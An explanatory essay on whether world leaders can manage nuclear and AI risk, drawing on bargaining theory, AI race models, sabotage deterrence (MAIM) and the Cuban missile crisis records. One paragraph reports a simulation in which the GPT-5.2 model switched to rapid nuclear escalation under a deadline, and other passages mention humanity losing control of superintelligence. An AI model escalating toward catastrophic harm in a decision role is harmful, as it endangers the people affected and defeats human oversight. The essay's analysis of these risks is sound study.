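# Do today's world leaders have the judgement to manage nuclear and AI risk?

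## The question and how it can be answered

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in each of them at most a handful of political leaders decide whether to use them. In some, one person can give the order without anyone else's consent, which is called sole launch authority. The same leaders will have a large say in whether their countries slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence, share the technology or race to build it. Either nuclear war or advanced AI could kill a large share of humanity or permanently end its control of its future, so the outcome may depend on the judgement of very few people. Judgement here means the ability to estimate risks accurately, weigh options, revise a view on new evidence and choose well under uncertainty. Historians, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about how much of it leaders have, partly because judgement is hard to measure.

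### Which decisions fall to leaders

In a nuclear crisis a leader decides what to demand, what to concede, whether to put forces on alert and, in the last resort, whether to strike. Most of this is crisis bargaining, which is negotiation through words or military moves that may lead to war if it fails. Subordinates also matter. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, credits base commanders and submarine captains with stopping escalations that technical or organisational malfunctions had started. But leaders still make the largest choices. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, compared American documents with the strategic theories of the Cold War and concluded that, on questions of nuclear war, officials almost always carry out what the president decides. Pelopidas (2019), in *France*, a survey of the French nuclear command system, describes the president as similarly dominant there.

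Authority over AI is more scattered because private companies build the systems, but governments decide whether to regulate those companies, whether to fund a national programme and what to agree with rivals. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most competent humans at most mental tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers in a race between countries to build such AI: the other side may win, fear of a shift in power may start a war, and humanity may lose control of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, whichever country builds it first. President Donald Trump has claimed that a smart president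 is all it takes to rein in AI, which would make controlling it depend almost entirely on one person's judgement.

Most bad policy can be corrected later, but a large nuclear war might not be. In 1964 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that about 400 weapons would kill a quarter of the Soviet population, and Katzenstein reports that the nuclear states held about 13,400 by 2020. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes the same point about AI, warning that if people lose control of a strong system, they may have no ability to cope. The paper describes how reliable decision-makers must therefore be using an engineering measure, "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. No number of nines is enough for a failure that nobody can undo, though some number is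 enough for most machines. If such failures happen at random at a steady rate, each further nine makes the expected wait ten times longer. Katzenstein cites the statistician Nate Silver's figure of about 0.35% a year for large-scale nuclear war, which is roughly two and a half nines and means an average wait of under 300 years.

### The argument

The case for doubting leaders' skill runs as follows.

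1. The outcome of a nuclear crisis, or of a race for superintelligence, may depend on how a few leaders bargain with one another.
2. Voters, parties and ruling circles chose those leaders for other abilities, such as winning elections or outlasting rivals.
3. Leaders' record in bargaining of this kind is short and mixed, and luck explains part of it.
4. Their skill at it is therefore uncertain.

The claim that world leaders' skill at managing these risks is uncertain is weaker than the claim that it is poor, which some writers make. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), allowed that one could argue for giving humanity a B- in risk management because it is muddling along, but he thought survival too important to leave to leaders who had built and kept the present nuclear arsenals. In their *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*,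 the Future of Life Institute and the Elders, a group of former statesmen and other public figures, say that too many leaders lack "the political will or capability to take decisive action". Anyone making the stronger claim has to show that leaders do the job poorly, while the weaker claim requires only that the evidence fit both good and poor skill. A strong enough record in either direction would refute the weaker claim. Uncertainty about leaders' skill can still be a reason to ask for additional safeguards, even without proof that their skill is poor.

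Leaders' bargaining decides the outcome only if some peaceful arrangement would serve every side's interests. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* distinguishes two situations that very fast AI progress might produce: "fundamental instability", where no such arrangement exists, and "failure to navigate", where one exists but leaders miss it. Leaders' skill matters a great deal in the second situation but little in the first, and nobody knows which is more likely.

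The claim about selection is also complicated by the fact that people who reach the top of politics have usually bargained their way there. Some of that practice may carry over to a crisis with a foreign power, but we need evidence to know whether it does.

In *Historical Case Study*, Bennett counts twelve well-documented contexts since 1945 in which top leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons. His broad definition covers any occasion when a senior leader or commander argued for nuclear use in a high-level meeting, authorised a study of it during a crisis, sounded out another state about it, gave conditional orders for it or raised the alert level. Even so, the list is short. American officials were involved in eleven of the twelve, and the latest dates from 1973. No current head of government was in power during any of them.

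### The case for trusting leaders, and the alternatives

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That would have astonished the experts of the late 1940s, many of whom doubted that civilisation would last much longer. In *"On the brink"—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge were prudent, with rare exceptions. Gavin adds that American fears of nuclear use stayed high and drove costly policies, even as the danger of all-out thermonuclear war fell greatly. By contrast, Pelopidas argues in *Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House report, that declassified documents and interviews suggest the world has been lucky. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who leans towards the gloomier reading, observed in *How good is humanity at coordination?* that people's views of the nuclear record tend to correlate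 with their estimates of the danger from AI.

Leaders also have strong reasons to avoid disaster, since a nuclear war would probably destroy their countries and might well kill them. But *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that competition can lead states to risk everyone's extinction rather than accept their own defeat; fear of falling behind drove both superpowers to build ever more destructive arsenals. A leader who expects to gain from a war while others bear the losses also has weaker reasons to avoid it than the country does.

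Advisers are a further safeguard, if the leader listens to them. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, writes that President Jimmy Carter grew tired of Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's opposition to the 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. By her account, Carter held the decisive meetings when he knew Vance could not attend. She expects the problem to be worse where a ruler prizes loyalty over competence and advisers fear for their jobs or their lives.

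The hardest question for the sceptic is who would make these decisions better than heads of government. The alternatives are generals, legislatures, expert committees or machines, and none is obviously better placed. In several of Bennett's cases, the pressure to use nuclear weapons came from the leader's subordinates. Defense Secretary James Forrestal recommended a preventive strike on the Soviet Union in 1948. General Douglas MacArthur repeatedly asked for authority to use nuclear weapons in Korea in 1951. In 1973 Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, turned down her defence minister's request to prepare a demonstration blast. These cases count in leaders' favour, although an official who proposes a strike knows that somebody else will answer for it, and might choose differently if the final decision were theirs.

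AI models have odd faults of their own. *Shall we play a game*, a King's College London paper, describes how GPT-5.2 behaved in simulated nuclear crises. The OpenAI model, which newer ones have since replaced, mostly avoided escalation when the scenario had no time limit, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate further than it would. Under a deadline, it switched to rapid nuclear escalation.

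A leader may be the best person available and still not be good enough for a task that allows almost no failures. The same leader may also decide better under one procedure than another, which is why McDermott proposes checklists of questions that leaders must answer before they can authorise a nuclear launch.

### The parts of judgement

"Good judgement" is too vague to test as a whole. It has at least five parts that researchers can examine separately, and a leader may be strong in one and weak in another.

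Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events occur. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Overconfidence is claiming more certainty than the record supports, and able people are as capable of it as anyone: in McDermott's example, a student who expects a perfect score and gets 90 percent is overconfident, however badly the rest of the class did. (Chatham House, the London research institute, also uses the word more loosely, for policymakers who overrate their own forces and underrate the consequences of such choices as neglecting arms control.)

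Calibration improves when people make frequent predictions and quickly learn whether they were right. This is why weather forecasters are good at predicting short-term rain but worse at predicting hurricanes and tornadoes, which are rarer. Nuclear crises are much rarer still, so leaders have almost no repetition to learn from, and they can always dismiss a wrong forecast as a one-off. The way they came to power may make their judgement worse. McDermott, drawing on the political scientist Stephen Rosen, argues that exaggerated confidence often helps a tyrant win power, after which he trusts his instincts against the evidence. Confidence also attracts allies, and people bluff most convincingly when they believe the bluff. The same confidence that helps a leader win a confrontation can therefore lead them to misjudge how dangerous it is.

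Reading an opponent means estimating what the other side wants, fears and will do. People often explain their own harsh acts by circumstances and other people's by character, so each side in a crisis tends to see hostility when the other may only be responding to pressure. A related error is misjudging an opponent's resolve. According to McDermott, Vladimir Putin expected the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to succeed in three days.

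Finding a deal is a separate ability, since a leader can understand an opponent well and still fail to see a possible settlement. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* lists ways this could happen during rapid AI progress. Leaders may misunderstand their strategic position and hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair. The only workable agreement may also be too complicated and unfamiliar for them to trust in time.

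Restraint is the ability to hold back from using force when anger, public opinion or a deadline pushes towards it. The psychological obstacle is what researchers call the prominence effect. Once people see an act as protecting their own side, they give that value so much more weight than others that they can justify enormous harm to outsiders. Restraint can also be excessive, and GPT-5.2's opponents benefited when it showed too much.

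Finally, willingness to change course means looking for evidence against one's own plan and acting on what one finds. People find it easier to think of reasons they are right than reasons they might be wrong. Slow, deliberate thinking helps, but McDermott notes that people are least likely to do it under the threat, uncertainty and time pressure of a crisis.

### Why outcomes mislead

Results are a poor measure of a leader's judgement because bad decisions can turn out well. If a leader turns down a fair settlement and makes a threat that carries a one-in-three risk of war, the crisis will still end in peace two times in three, and the threat will look like firmness that worked. A leader who took the same gamble in three separate crises would have about a 30% chance (two-thirds cubed) of avoiding war in all three.

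One peaceful ending should therefore change an observer's opinion of a leader only a little. Suppose the observer thinks the leader is equally likely to be careful, with a 1% risk of war in each crisis, or reckless, with a risk of one in three. A crisis ends peacefully 99% of the time with a careful leader and 67% of the time with a reckless one, so by Bayes' rule one peaceful ending raises the chance that the leader is careful from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.67), or about 60%. Five peaceful crises in a row would raise it to about 88%, but hardly any leader has had five.

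Many researchers therefore assess the quality of a leader's decision process separately from the outcome. They look at which options the leader considered, what information the leader sought and what dissent the leader heard. But a good process can still end in disaster, and researchers need to test whether it improves the odds of a good outcome.

Survivorship bias makes outcomes an even less reliable guide to judgement. If ninety leaders took the one-in-three gamble, about sixty would survive, and a historian who read only the survivors' memoirs would see no failures. Katzenstein writes that because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended peacefully, people first described it as a victory of cool heads. But former secretary of state Dean Acheson, quoted in Nautilus, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck". Pelopidas (2017) argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that failures to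 learn from such episodes feed overconfidence in governments' ability to control the next one.

Tegmark and Nick Bostrom went further in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, arguing that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived, so survival alone does not show that the danger is small. Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, where he compares two studies of a diet. A researcher who seeks out centenarians learns nothing about their diet from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack, but one who picks young people at random and then sees them all reach 100 learns a good deal. Thomas argues that the long survival of life on Earth can be informative in the same way as the second study, and is evidence that the rate of catastrophe is low. His argument concerns events that could end all life, but it applies more easily to nuclear war, which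 would probably leave survivors to record it.

If Thomas is right, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 does count in leaders' favour. How much it counts can be calculated. With a constant annual risk of nuclear war, the chance of eighty years without one is as follows:

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of eighty years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.35% | 76% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
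| 5% | 2% |

Eighty years without a nuclear war make an annual risk of 5% hard to believe. They barely help to choose between 0.1% and 1%, although the higher figure would mean a war every century on average. The risk is also concentrated in crises rather than spread evenly over time. Near misses can add some information. *Less Hollywood more car crash*, from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, grants that calm judgement usually prevails in them but stresses their number. Thirty incidents, each with a 1% chance of war, would together carry a 26% chance of at least one war. Governments hide such incidents, so Bennett treats the known ones as giving a minimum estimate of the risk.

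### The kinds of evidence

Nearly all this history is nuclear. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI and listed the objections to the comparison: AI has uses throughout the economy, private firms develop it, outsiders find it hard to detect, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful for describing strategic problems and for showing which nuclear solutions will not work for AI. The two cases differ less when the question is leaders' judgement, because the same offices, and often the same people, face both problems.

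Bargaining theory shows when a peaceful deal exists and what a leader would have to know to reach it, but not whether real leaders know it. Historians can follow decisions almost hour by hour in the few crises whose archives are open. Scholars who score many crises on a common scale can check whether careful procedure is associated with better results, though knowing how a crisis ended may bias their scores. Statistics on leaders' careers cover far more people, few of whom ever faced a nuclear decision. Experiments with politicians and officials measure calibration and bias directly, but the stakes are low. Wargames, in which people or AI models play decision-makers in an invented crisis, can explore situations that have never occurred, but no lives depend on the players' choices. Laws and command arrangements determine how much damage one person's bad judgement could do. The conduct of current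 leaders is the most relevant evidence, but many of the papers are secret and many of the consequences have yet to arrive.

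## What bargaining theory asks of leaders

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so two governments in a dispute could usually do better by agreeing beforehand to the division a war would probably produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon set aside foolish and self-serving leaders and asked why rational ones might still fight. His model separates the wars that better judgement could prevent from those it could not.

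### A dispute over 100

Two states dispute a prize worth 100, such as a province. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of winning the whole prize, and the war does 20 worth of damage to each. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each side on average. Neither should accept less than 30 in negotiations, but any split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off than war. These splits form the bargaining range.

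More generally, suppose A would win with probability p, and war would cost A a fraction a of the prize and B a fraction b. A's share of any acceptable deal then lies between p − a and p + b. This range is a + b wide, so its width depends on the cost of war and not on which side is stronger. If A's chance of winning rises to 80%, the range moves to 60–100 but is still 40 wide. B should expect a worse deal but has no more reason to fight than before.

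For this result, Fearon assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that leaders dislike gambling on a war they might lose, and that the states can divide the prize. He thinks all three assumptions usually hold, with Hitler as a possible exception to the second. Governments can divide most things by adding money or other concessions to a deal. In 1898, President William McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible. For instance, the states could draw lots for it and avoid the losses from fighting.

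### When both sides expect to win

Optimism can eliminate the bargaining range. In the table, the true odds are still even and each side would still lose 20 by fighting, but both leaders overestimate their own chances of winning.

| Each leader's estimate of winning | Least each will accept | Splits that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30–70 to 70–30 |
| 60% | 40 | 40–60 to 60–40 |
| 70% | 50 | 50–50 only |
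| 80% | 60 | none |
| 100% | 80 | none |

No deal is possible once the two leaders' errors add up to more than the combined cost of war, which is 40 points here. Each leader can contribute half of that error without noticing, and experiments have found that overconfidence is common among officials.

The same arithmetic gives a different result for nuclear war. If war cost each side 500, even two leaders certain of victory would each value war at −400 and prefer to settle. Overrating the chance of victory therefore matters less in a nuclear crisis than underrating the cost. Suppose a limited strike would cost a leader 10 if it stayed limited and 1,000 if it led to all-out nuclear war. With a 1% chance of escalation, the expected cost is about 20, the same as the ordinary war above. With a 10% chance, it is 109, which is more than the prize is worth. To decide well, the leader must be able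 to tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance of an event that has never happened.

### Secrets and bluffs

Rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win a war. Fearon concludes that when rational leaders disagree, each must have private information, such as the quality of their troops or how much they would endure to win. Sharing it would resolve the disagreement, but a state that wants a better deal has reason to exaggerate its strength and resolve, so its rival has reason to ignore what it says.

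In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Strength can be as hard to reveal as resolve. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50%. Japan knew from its spies how weak the Russian forces in the region were. But Japan could not prove its own strength by announcing it, and revealing its plan would have made winning harder.

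A leader who lacks such information may reasonably choose to risk war. Suppose A thinks B would lose either 10 or 45 in a war, with equal probability. B would then accept a split that gave A 60 in the first case or 95 in the second. If A demands 60, it is sure to get it. If A demands 95, it has an even chance of getting 95 and an even chance of a war worth 30 to A, for an average of 62.5. Demanding 95 is slightly better on average, so a leader could estimate every number correctly and still choose a 50% risk of war.

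A state can make its threats believable by accepting losses or risks that a bluffing state would hesitate to accept, such as by mobilising its army or staking its leader's reputation on a promise to fight. These signals may prevent a war by showing that a threat is real, but they may also start one, since the actions that best prove resolve often make backing down difficult.

### Brinkmanship

Nuclear weapons make this dilemma worse. A threat to start a nuclear war over a province is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a leader can instead credibly threaten to raise the chance of a war that nobody chooses, for example by putting forces on alert or sending ships where they might collide with the enemy's. Deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to make the other side yield is called brinkmanship.

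Fearon returned to Schelling's ideas in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which strength and skill matter most, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which states bid by accepting risk. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Kim Jong Un, for instance, plausibly cares more about staying in power than his adversaries care about removing him.

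Suppose that a leader values winning a crisis at 100, conceding at 0 and nuclear war at −1,000. The leader should prefer conceding once the risk of war exceeds 100/1,100, or about 9%. An opponent who values winning at only 50 should concede at about 5%. If both leaders knew these limits, the opponent would concede at once. Since they do not, each raises the risk a little and waits for the other to concede.

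Brinkmanship therefore requires unusual skills. A leader has to estimate small probabilities, guess the opponent's limit and be able to stop. Five steps that each carry a 2% risk of war add up to a risk of nearly 10%. A leader who thinks each step carries only a 0.5% risk will believe the total is 2.5%, and may continue well past the point where conceding would have been wiser.

### When power is about to shift

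Leaders who agree about everything, including their chances in a war, may still fight if one of them cannot make a believable promise. Suppose the prize is worth 100 a year for three years, and the winner of a war keeps it for the remaining years. War costs each side 20, as before. The odds are even this year, but from next year A will have a 90% chance of winning.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 300 − 20 = 130. If it waits, a war next year will be worth 0.1 × 200 − 20 = 0 to B, so A will be able to take everything in the second and third years. Today A can offer at most this year's 100, which is less than 130, so B attacks. Yet an even split in all three years would give each side 150, which both prefer to war. B cannot accept that deal because nothing would make A honour it once A was stronger, a difficulty known as a commitment problem.

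In Fearon's general version, which has no final year, B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, b is B's cost of war as a fraction of one year's prize, and δ is the weight B gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. If A's chance goes from 50% to 90%, δ is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.002, so the sudden shift easily outweighs a modest cost of war. A larger cost can restore peace. In the three-year example, B would accept its decline if war cost it more than 50. Powell traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power.

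B fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect A to attack. Some German leaders had this fear about Russia's growing army in 1914, and Russia could not credibly promise to use its future strength with restraint in the Balkans. A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of what is making it stronger. European powers once did something similar when they let rivals take territory to match their own gains. To do this, a leader has to see the danger early and persuade people at home to give up an advantage they have not yet enjoyed.

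A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. If whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time, each side can expect 0.75 × 100 − 20 = 55 from a surprise attack, and no split of 100 gives both sides that much. Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel but dare not turn their backs. He doubts that the advantage has often been large enough to rule out a deal, since even in 1914 leaders did not think they had to attack no matter what the diplomats agreed. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to attacking, which leaves less room for mistakes.

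### Leaders who gain from war

So far, we have assumed that each leader wants what is best for the country. But a leader may also gain popularity or a firmer hold on office from winning a war. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, call a leader politically biased when the leader's ratio of risk to reward from a war differs from the country's. If neither leader is biased and both countries can be held to an agreement, some payment from one to the other can always prevent war, but if the bias is strong enough, no payment can.

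Suppose A's leader would gain personal rewards worth 20 from victory but not from a treaty, and bears only a quarter of the cost of war. War is then worth 0.5 × 120 − 5 = 55 to the leader but still only 30 to the country. If B's leader is unbiased, peace is possible, but A must now receive between 55 and 70. If both leaders are biased, each insists on 55 and there is no deal. A country might want a biased leader because it gets better terms when the other side's leader is unbiased. Jackson and Morelli (2007) find that when payments are possible, at least one country will choose a biased leader. Voters who favour a belligerent candidate may therefore be making a reasonable bet that the other side will not do the same.

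Fear of losing office can have a similar effect. The political scientists Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans argue that how a leader loses office matters. An elected leader who loses a vote can usually retire, but a ruler who falls to a coup or revolt may face exile, prison or death. Such a ruler may prefer a war with poor odds to a compromise that would provoke a coup or revolt. That choice may be terrible for the country even if the ruler has estimated every risk accurately.

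### A race for superintelligence

Superintelligence could create an extreme commitment problem if it gave the first country to build it lasting dominance over every rival. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use such power to threaten their survival. Penalties that look severe today might look trivial to a dominant country. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the country gained from it. The people who made the promise might also have left office or changed their minds by then. Any agreement on superintelligence between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would face these problems.

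Patell and Guest see two reasons for some optimism. A rival needs only enough confidence in American restraint to prefer waiting to going to war, and the United States may have to keep its promise only until the rival catches up.

The danger depends on how much power would shift, and informed people disagree about that. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, estimates a greater than 50% chance that a country would gain decisive dominance if it alone had superintelligence. A reader who had also investigated the question put the chance under 10%. Fearon's 2025 chapter supports the lower figure. To disarm a nuclear rival, a country would have to find and destroy all the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at once, using a plan that nobody could realistically test. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop smuggled bombs. If Fearon is right, a war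 to prevent superintelligence would be a blunder, but a leader who believed the higher estimate might still start one.

AI also makes it harder to know who is ahead. Delaney notes that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it. According to Rendall and colleagues, a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, as in the lower rows of the table.

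### Failure to navigate

The essay on AI takeoff and nuclear war builds on Fearon's theory. In his terms, its "failure to navigate" means that leaders fail to reach a deal even though a bargaining range still exists. Leaders could make large errors while appearing to act sensibly. National pride might rule out any deal that gave an international body some authority over AI. A dictator who hoped that AI would soon replace the officials and soldiers he relied on would have less reason to avoid an unpopular war.

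The essay's remedies are to give every government the same clear picture of the situation and to work out terms early. Those terms would have to share power over AI as well as its economic benefits, since many rulers value power for its own sake. This requires a moderate amount from leaders, who need not invent the settlement but must recognise a good one and trust it quickly.

One reply is that AI capable of causing such an upheaval would also be good at forecasting. Leaders heading for a disastrous war would receive well-calibrated warnings and could turn back. They would then need less skill at bargaining but would have to know when to trust the AI. A leader who has seen AI excel at other tasks may wrongly assume it is equally reliable in a crisis, and competition may leave no time to check. Rendall and colleagues add that AI short of superintelligence may overlook things that people grasp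 intuitively, and that adversaries can manipulate it. Fearon notes that there are no real test data on whether a war between the United States and China would turn nuclear. A leader could therefore hardly tell whether an AI's forecast was better than an adviser's guess.

Even a perfect forecast would not solve a commitment problem. In the three-year example, B attacks because it knows exactly what will happen. AI could help more by making promises enforceable, perhaps as an inspector or arbiter that both sides trusted, but according to the essay, the danger will probably arrive before such tools are ready.

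### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would rely on threats where promises are not credible. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on the training of a model and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. This expectation should deter every state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that MAIM already exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, but that governments must work to keep it stable. They recommend agreeing on clear steps of escalation, moving data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

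Sabotage is meant to prevent the shift in power, which would remove B's reason for war. But it requires leaders to detect a dangerous project, decide when it has gone too far, make their threat believable and keep any attack from growing into a war. Hendrycks and colleagues regard preparing the cyberattacks as a manageable technical task, but they class setting thresholds and signalling intent as "wicked problems", which have no clear solution and may get worse with each attempt to solve them.

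A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat behind MAIM is not credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The researcher adds that neither side's intelligence would be good enough to justify a war, and that it is unclear when to attack. If the researcher is right, MAIM amounts to brinkmanship in which neither side knows how far it can go before the other attacks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which examines the premises behind such schemes, treats the United States as a single decision-maker for simplicity, but a real president must also deal with generals, companies and Congress.

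### Models that favour a halt

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues from the same assumptions that the United States should not race, because a technology strong enough to defeat a superpower would give rivals a reason to attack and would endanger its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democracy.

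Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back than race as long as the other holds back too. A leader has to judge how likely the rival is to do so. Suppose, for example, that mutual restraint is worth 4, racing alone 3, a mutual race 1 and holding back while the rival races 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the leader thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to hold back. If racing alone were worth 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better whatever the rival did. In a trust dilemma, reliable inspections can be enough to stop the race because they give leaders evidence of what the rival is doing, so they don't have to guess.

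Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that must each race or pause. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. The best choice also depends on how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is and how bad a catastrophe would be. Depending on these values, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

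- In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause because catastrophe would be so costly.
- In *Preemption*, both race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe.
- In *Trust*, each will pause if it expects the other to.
- In *Subversion*, the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it.

Diplomatic skill is most valuable in the third of these worlds. In the first, leaders need only understand the danger, and in the second they would have to change the incentives before diplomacy could help. The states' choices depend on how bad their leaders believe a catastrophe would be, whether or not they are right.

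A simplified calculation shows how sensitive the choice is to the estimated risk. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a mutual pause is worth 0.5, a catastrophe is worth −C, and a state that races is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe. With a 15% risk of catastrophe, racing is better than pausing only if 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, so C must be below about 2.3. With a 5% risk, racing is better unless C is above 9. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of experts, whose median estimates for human extinction alone are often around 5%. Two leaders who consulted the same experts could therefore reasonably make opposite choices if one counted only extinction and the other also counted a permanent loss of control.

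Both models assume that leaders understand what superintelligence might do. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction. Such leaders would be less likely to start a war to stop a rival's project, but less likely to see the danger in their own.

### Rational leaders and real ones

Bargaining theory cannot show how skilled actual leaders are, and neither can outcomes alone. The leader who demanded 95 made no mistake and still faced an even chance of war, while two overconfident leaders may avoid war simply because it would be so destructive.

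Fearon argued that if leaders reasoned as his theory supposes, an opponent's refusal to back down would make them less confident of winning a war, since it would suggest that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often changed their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. He therefore suggested that limits on reasoning might explain more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. This was one scholar's impression in 1995, and testing it requires records of what leaders said to their advisers during a crisis.

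## The Cuban missile crisis in the archives

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. The crisis that followed brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than at any other time, and it left unusually full records of what leaders said to their advisers. President John F. Kennedy taped his meetings with a small group of officials who, from 23 October, met as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. Soviet and Cuban evidence began to emerge in the late 1980s, and the Russian defence ministry declassified more documents in May 2022.

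One weakness of the tapes as evidence of Kennedy's judgement is that he knew he was being recorded and could choose his words with historians in mind. Welch and Blight write in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that nobody else in the room knew, except possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general. The tapes are still far more reliable than memoirs. Sheldon Stern, a historian who has written three books about them, argues on the History News Network that they disprove much of *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's account, which shaped the public's idea of the crisis for decades.

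### Khrushchev's gamble

In the spring of 1962 the Soviet Union had only 20 or 30 intercontinental missiles, all of unreliable design, and American forces could strike 15 times as many targets, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis*. Premier Nikita Khrushchev saw that medium-range missiles in Cuba would threaten most of the United States much sooner and more cheaply than new long-range ones. He also wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government. The United States had sponsored a failed landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and was running a secret sabotage campaign called Operation Mongoose. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records, obtained files on Mongoose in 1989. The files support the Soviet and Cuban claim that fear of an American invasion prompted the deployment.

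Khrushchev had understandable reasons for the plan but did little to check that it would work. The plan depended on keeping the missiles secret until they were ready. *Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) describes how Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the Soviet missile forces, went to Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. Seven weeks later another general, Igor Statsenko, flew over the sites and saw that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. He and his colleagues told their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Khrushchev's son Sergei, a missile engineer, as saying he never understood how his father had believed "such primitive reasoning".

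The Americans made a different mistake. On 19 September their intelligence agencies concluded that missiles in Cuba would help the Soviet Union but that Khrushchev would not take such a risk. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed because he could not see why the Soviet Union would give Cuba such strong air defences unless it had something important to protect there.

Kennedy had staked his reputation on a public promise to act if Cuba became an offensive base. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later pointed out to him that Khrushchev had probably decided to send the missiles before hearing the warning. If so, the promise came too late to deter Khrushchev, but it still made it harder for Kennedy to accept the missiles. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," Kennedy told his advisers.

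### From air strike to blockade

Kennedy learned of the missiles on the morning of 16 October and met his advisers shortly before noon. By the end of that meeting he had nearly made up his mind. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said, according to the transcript published by the JFK Library, meaning bomb the missiles. He left open only whether to bomb airfields and invade as well. Bundy asked whether he had ruled out diplomacy.

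The group met again that evening. The transcript, which Naftali and Zelikow published in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, covers most of the options Kennedy considered over the following days.

| Option | Scale discussed on 16 October | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Private approach to Khrushchev or Castro | A message, perhaps with 24 hours to reply | Gives time to hide the missiles or make them ready |
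| Blockade and open surveillance | Stops new weapons from arriving | Leaves the existing missiles in place |
| Air strike on the missiles alone | At least 50 to 100 sorties (flights by single aircraft) | Some missiles would survive, and aircraft in Cuba could hit back |
| General air strike | Up to 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days | Would probably lead to an invasion |
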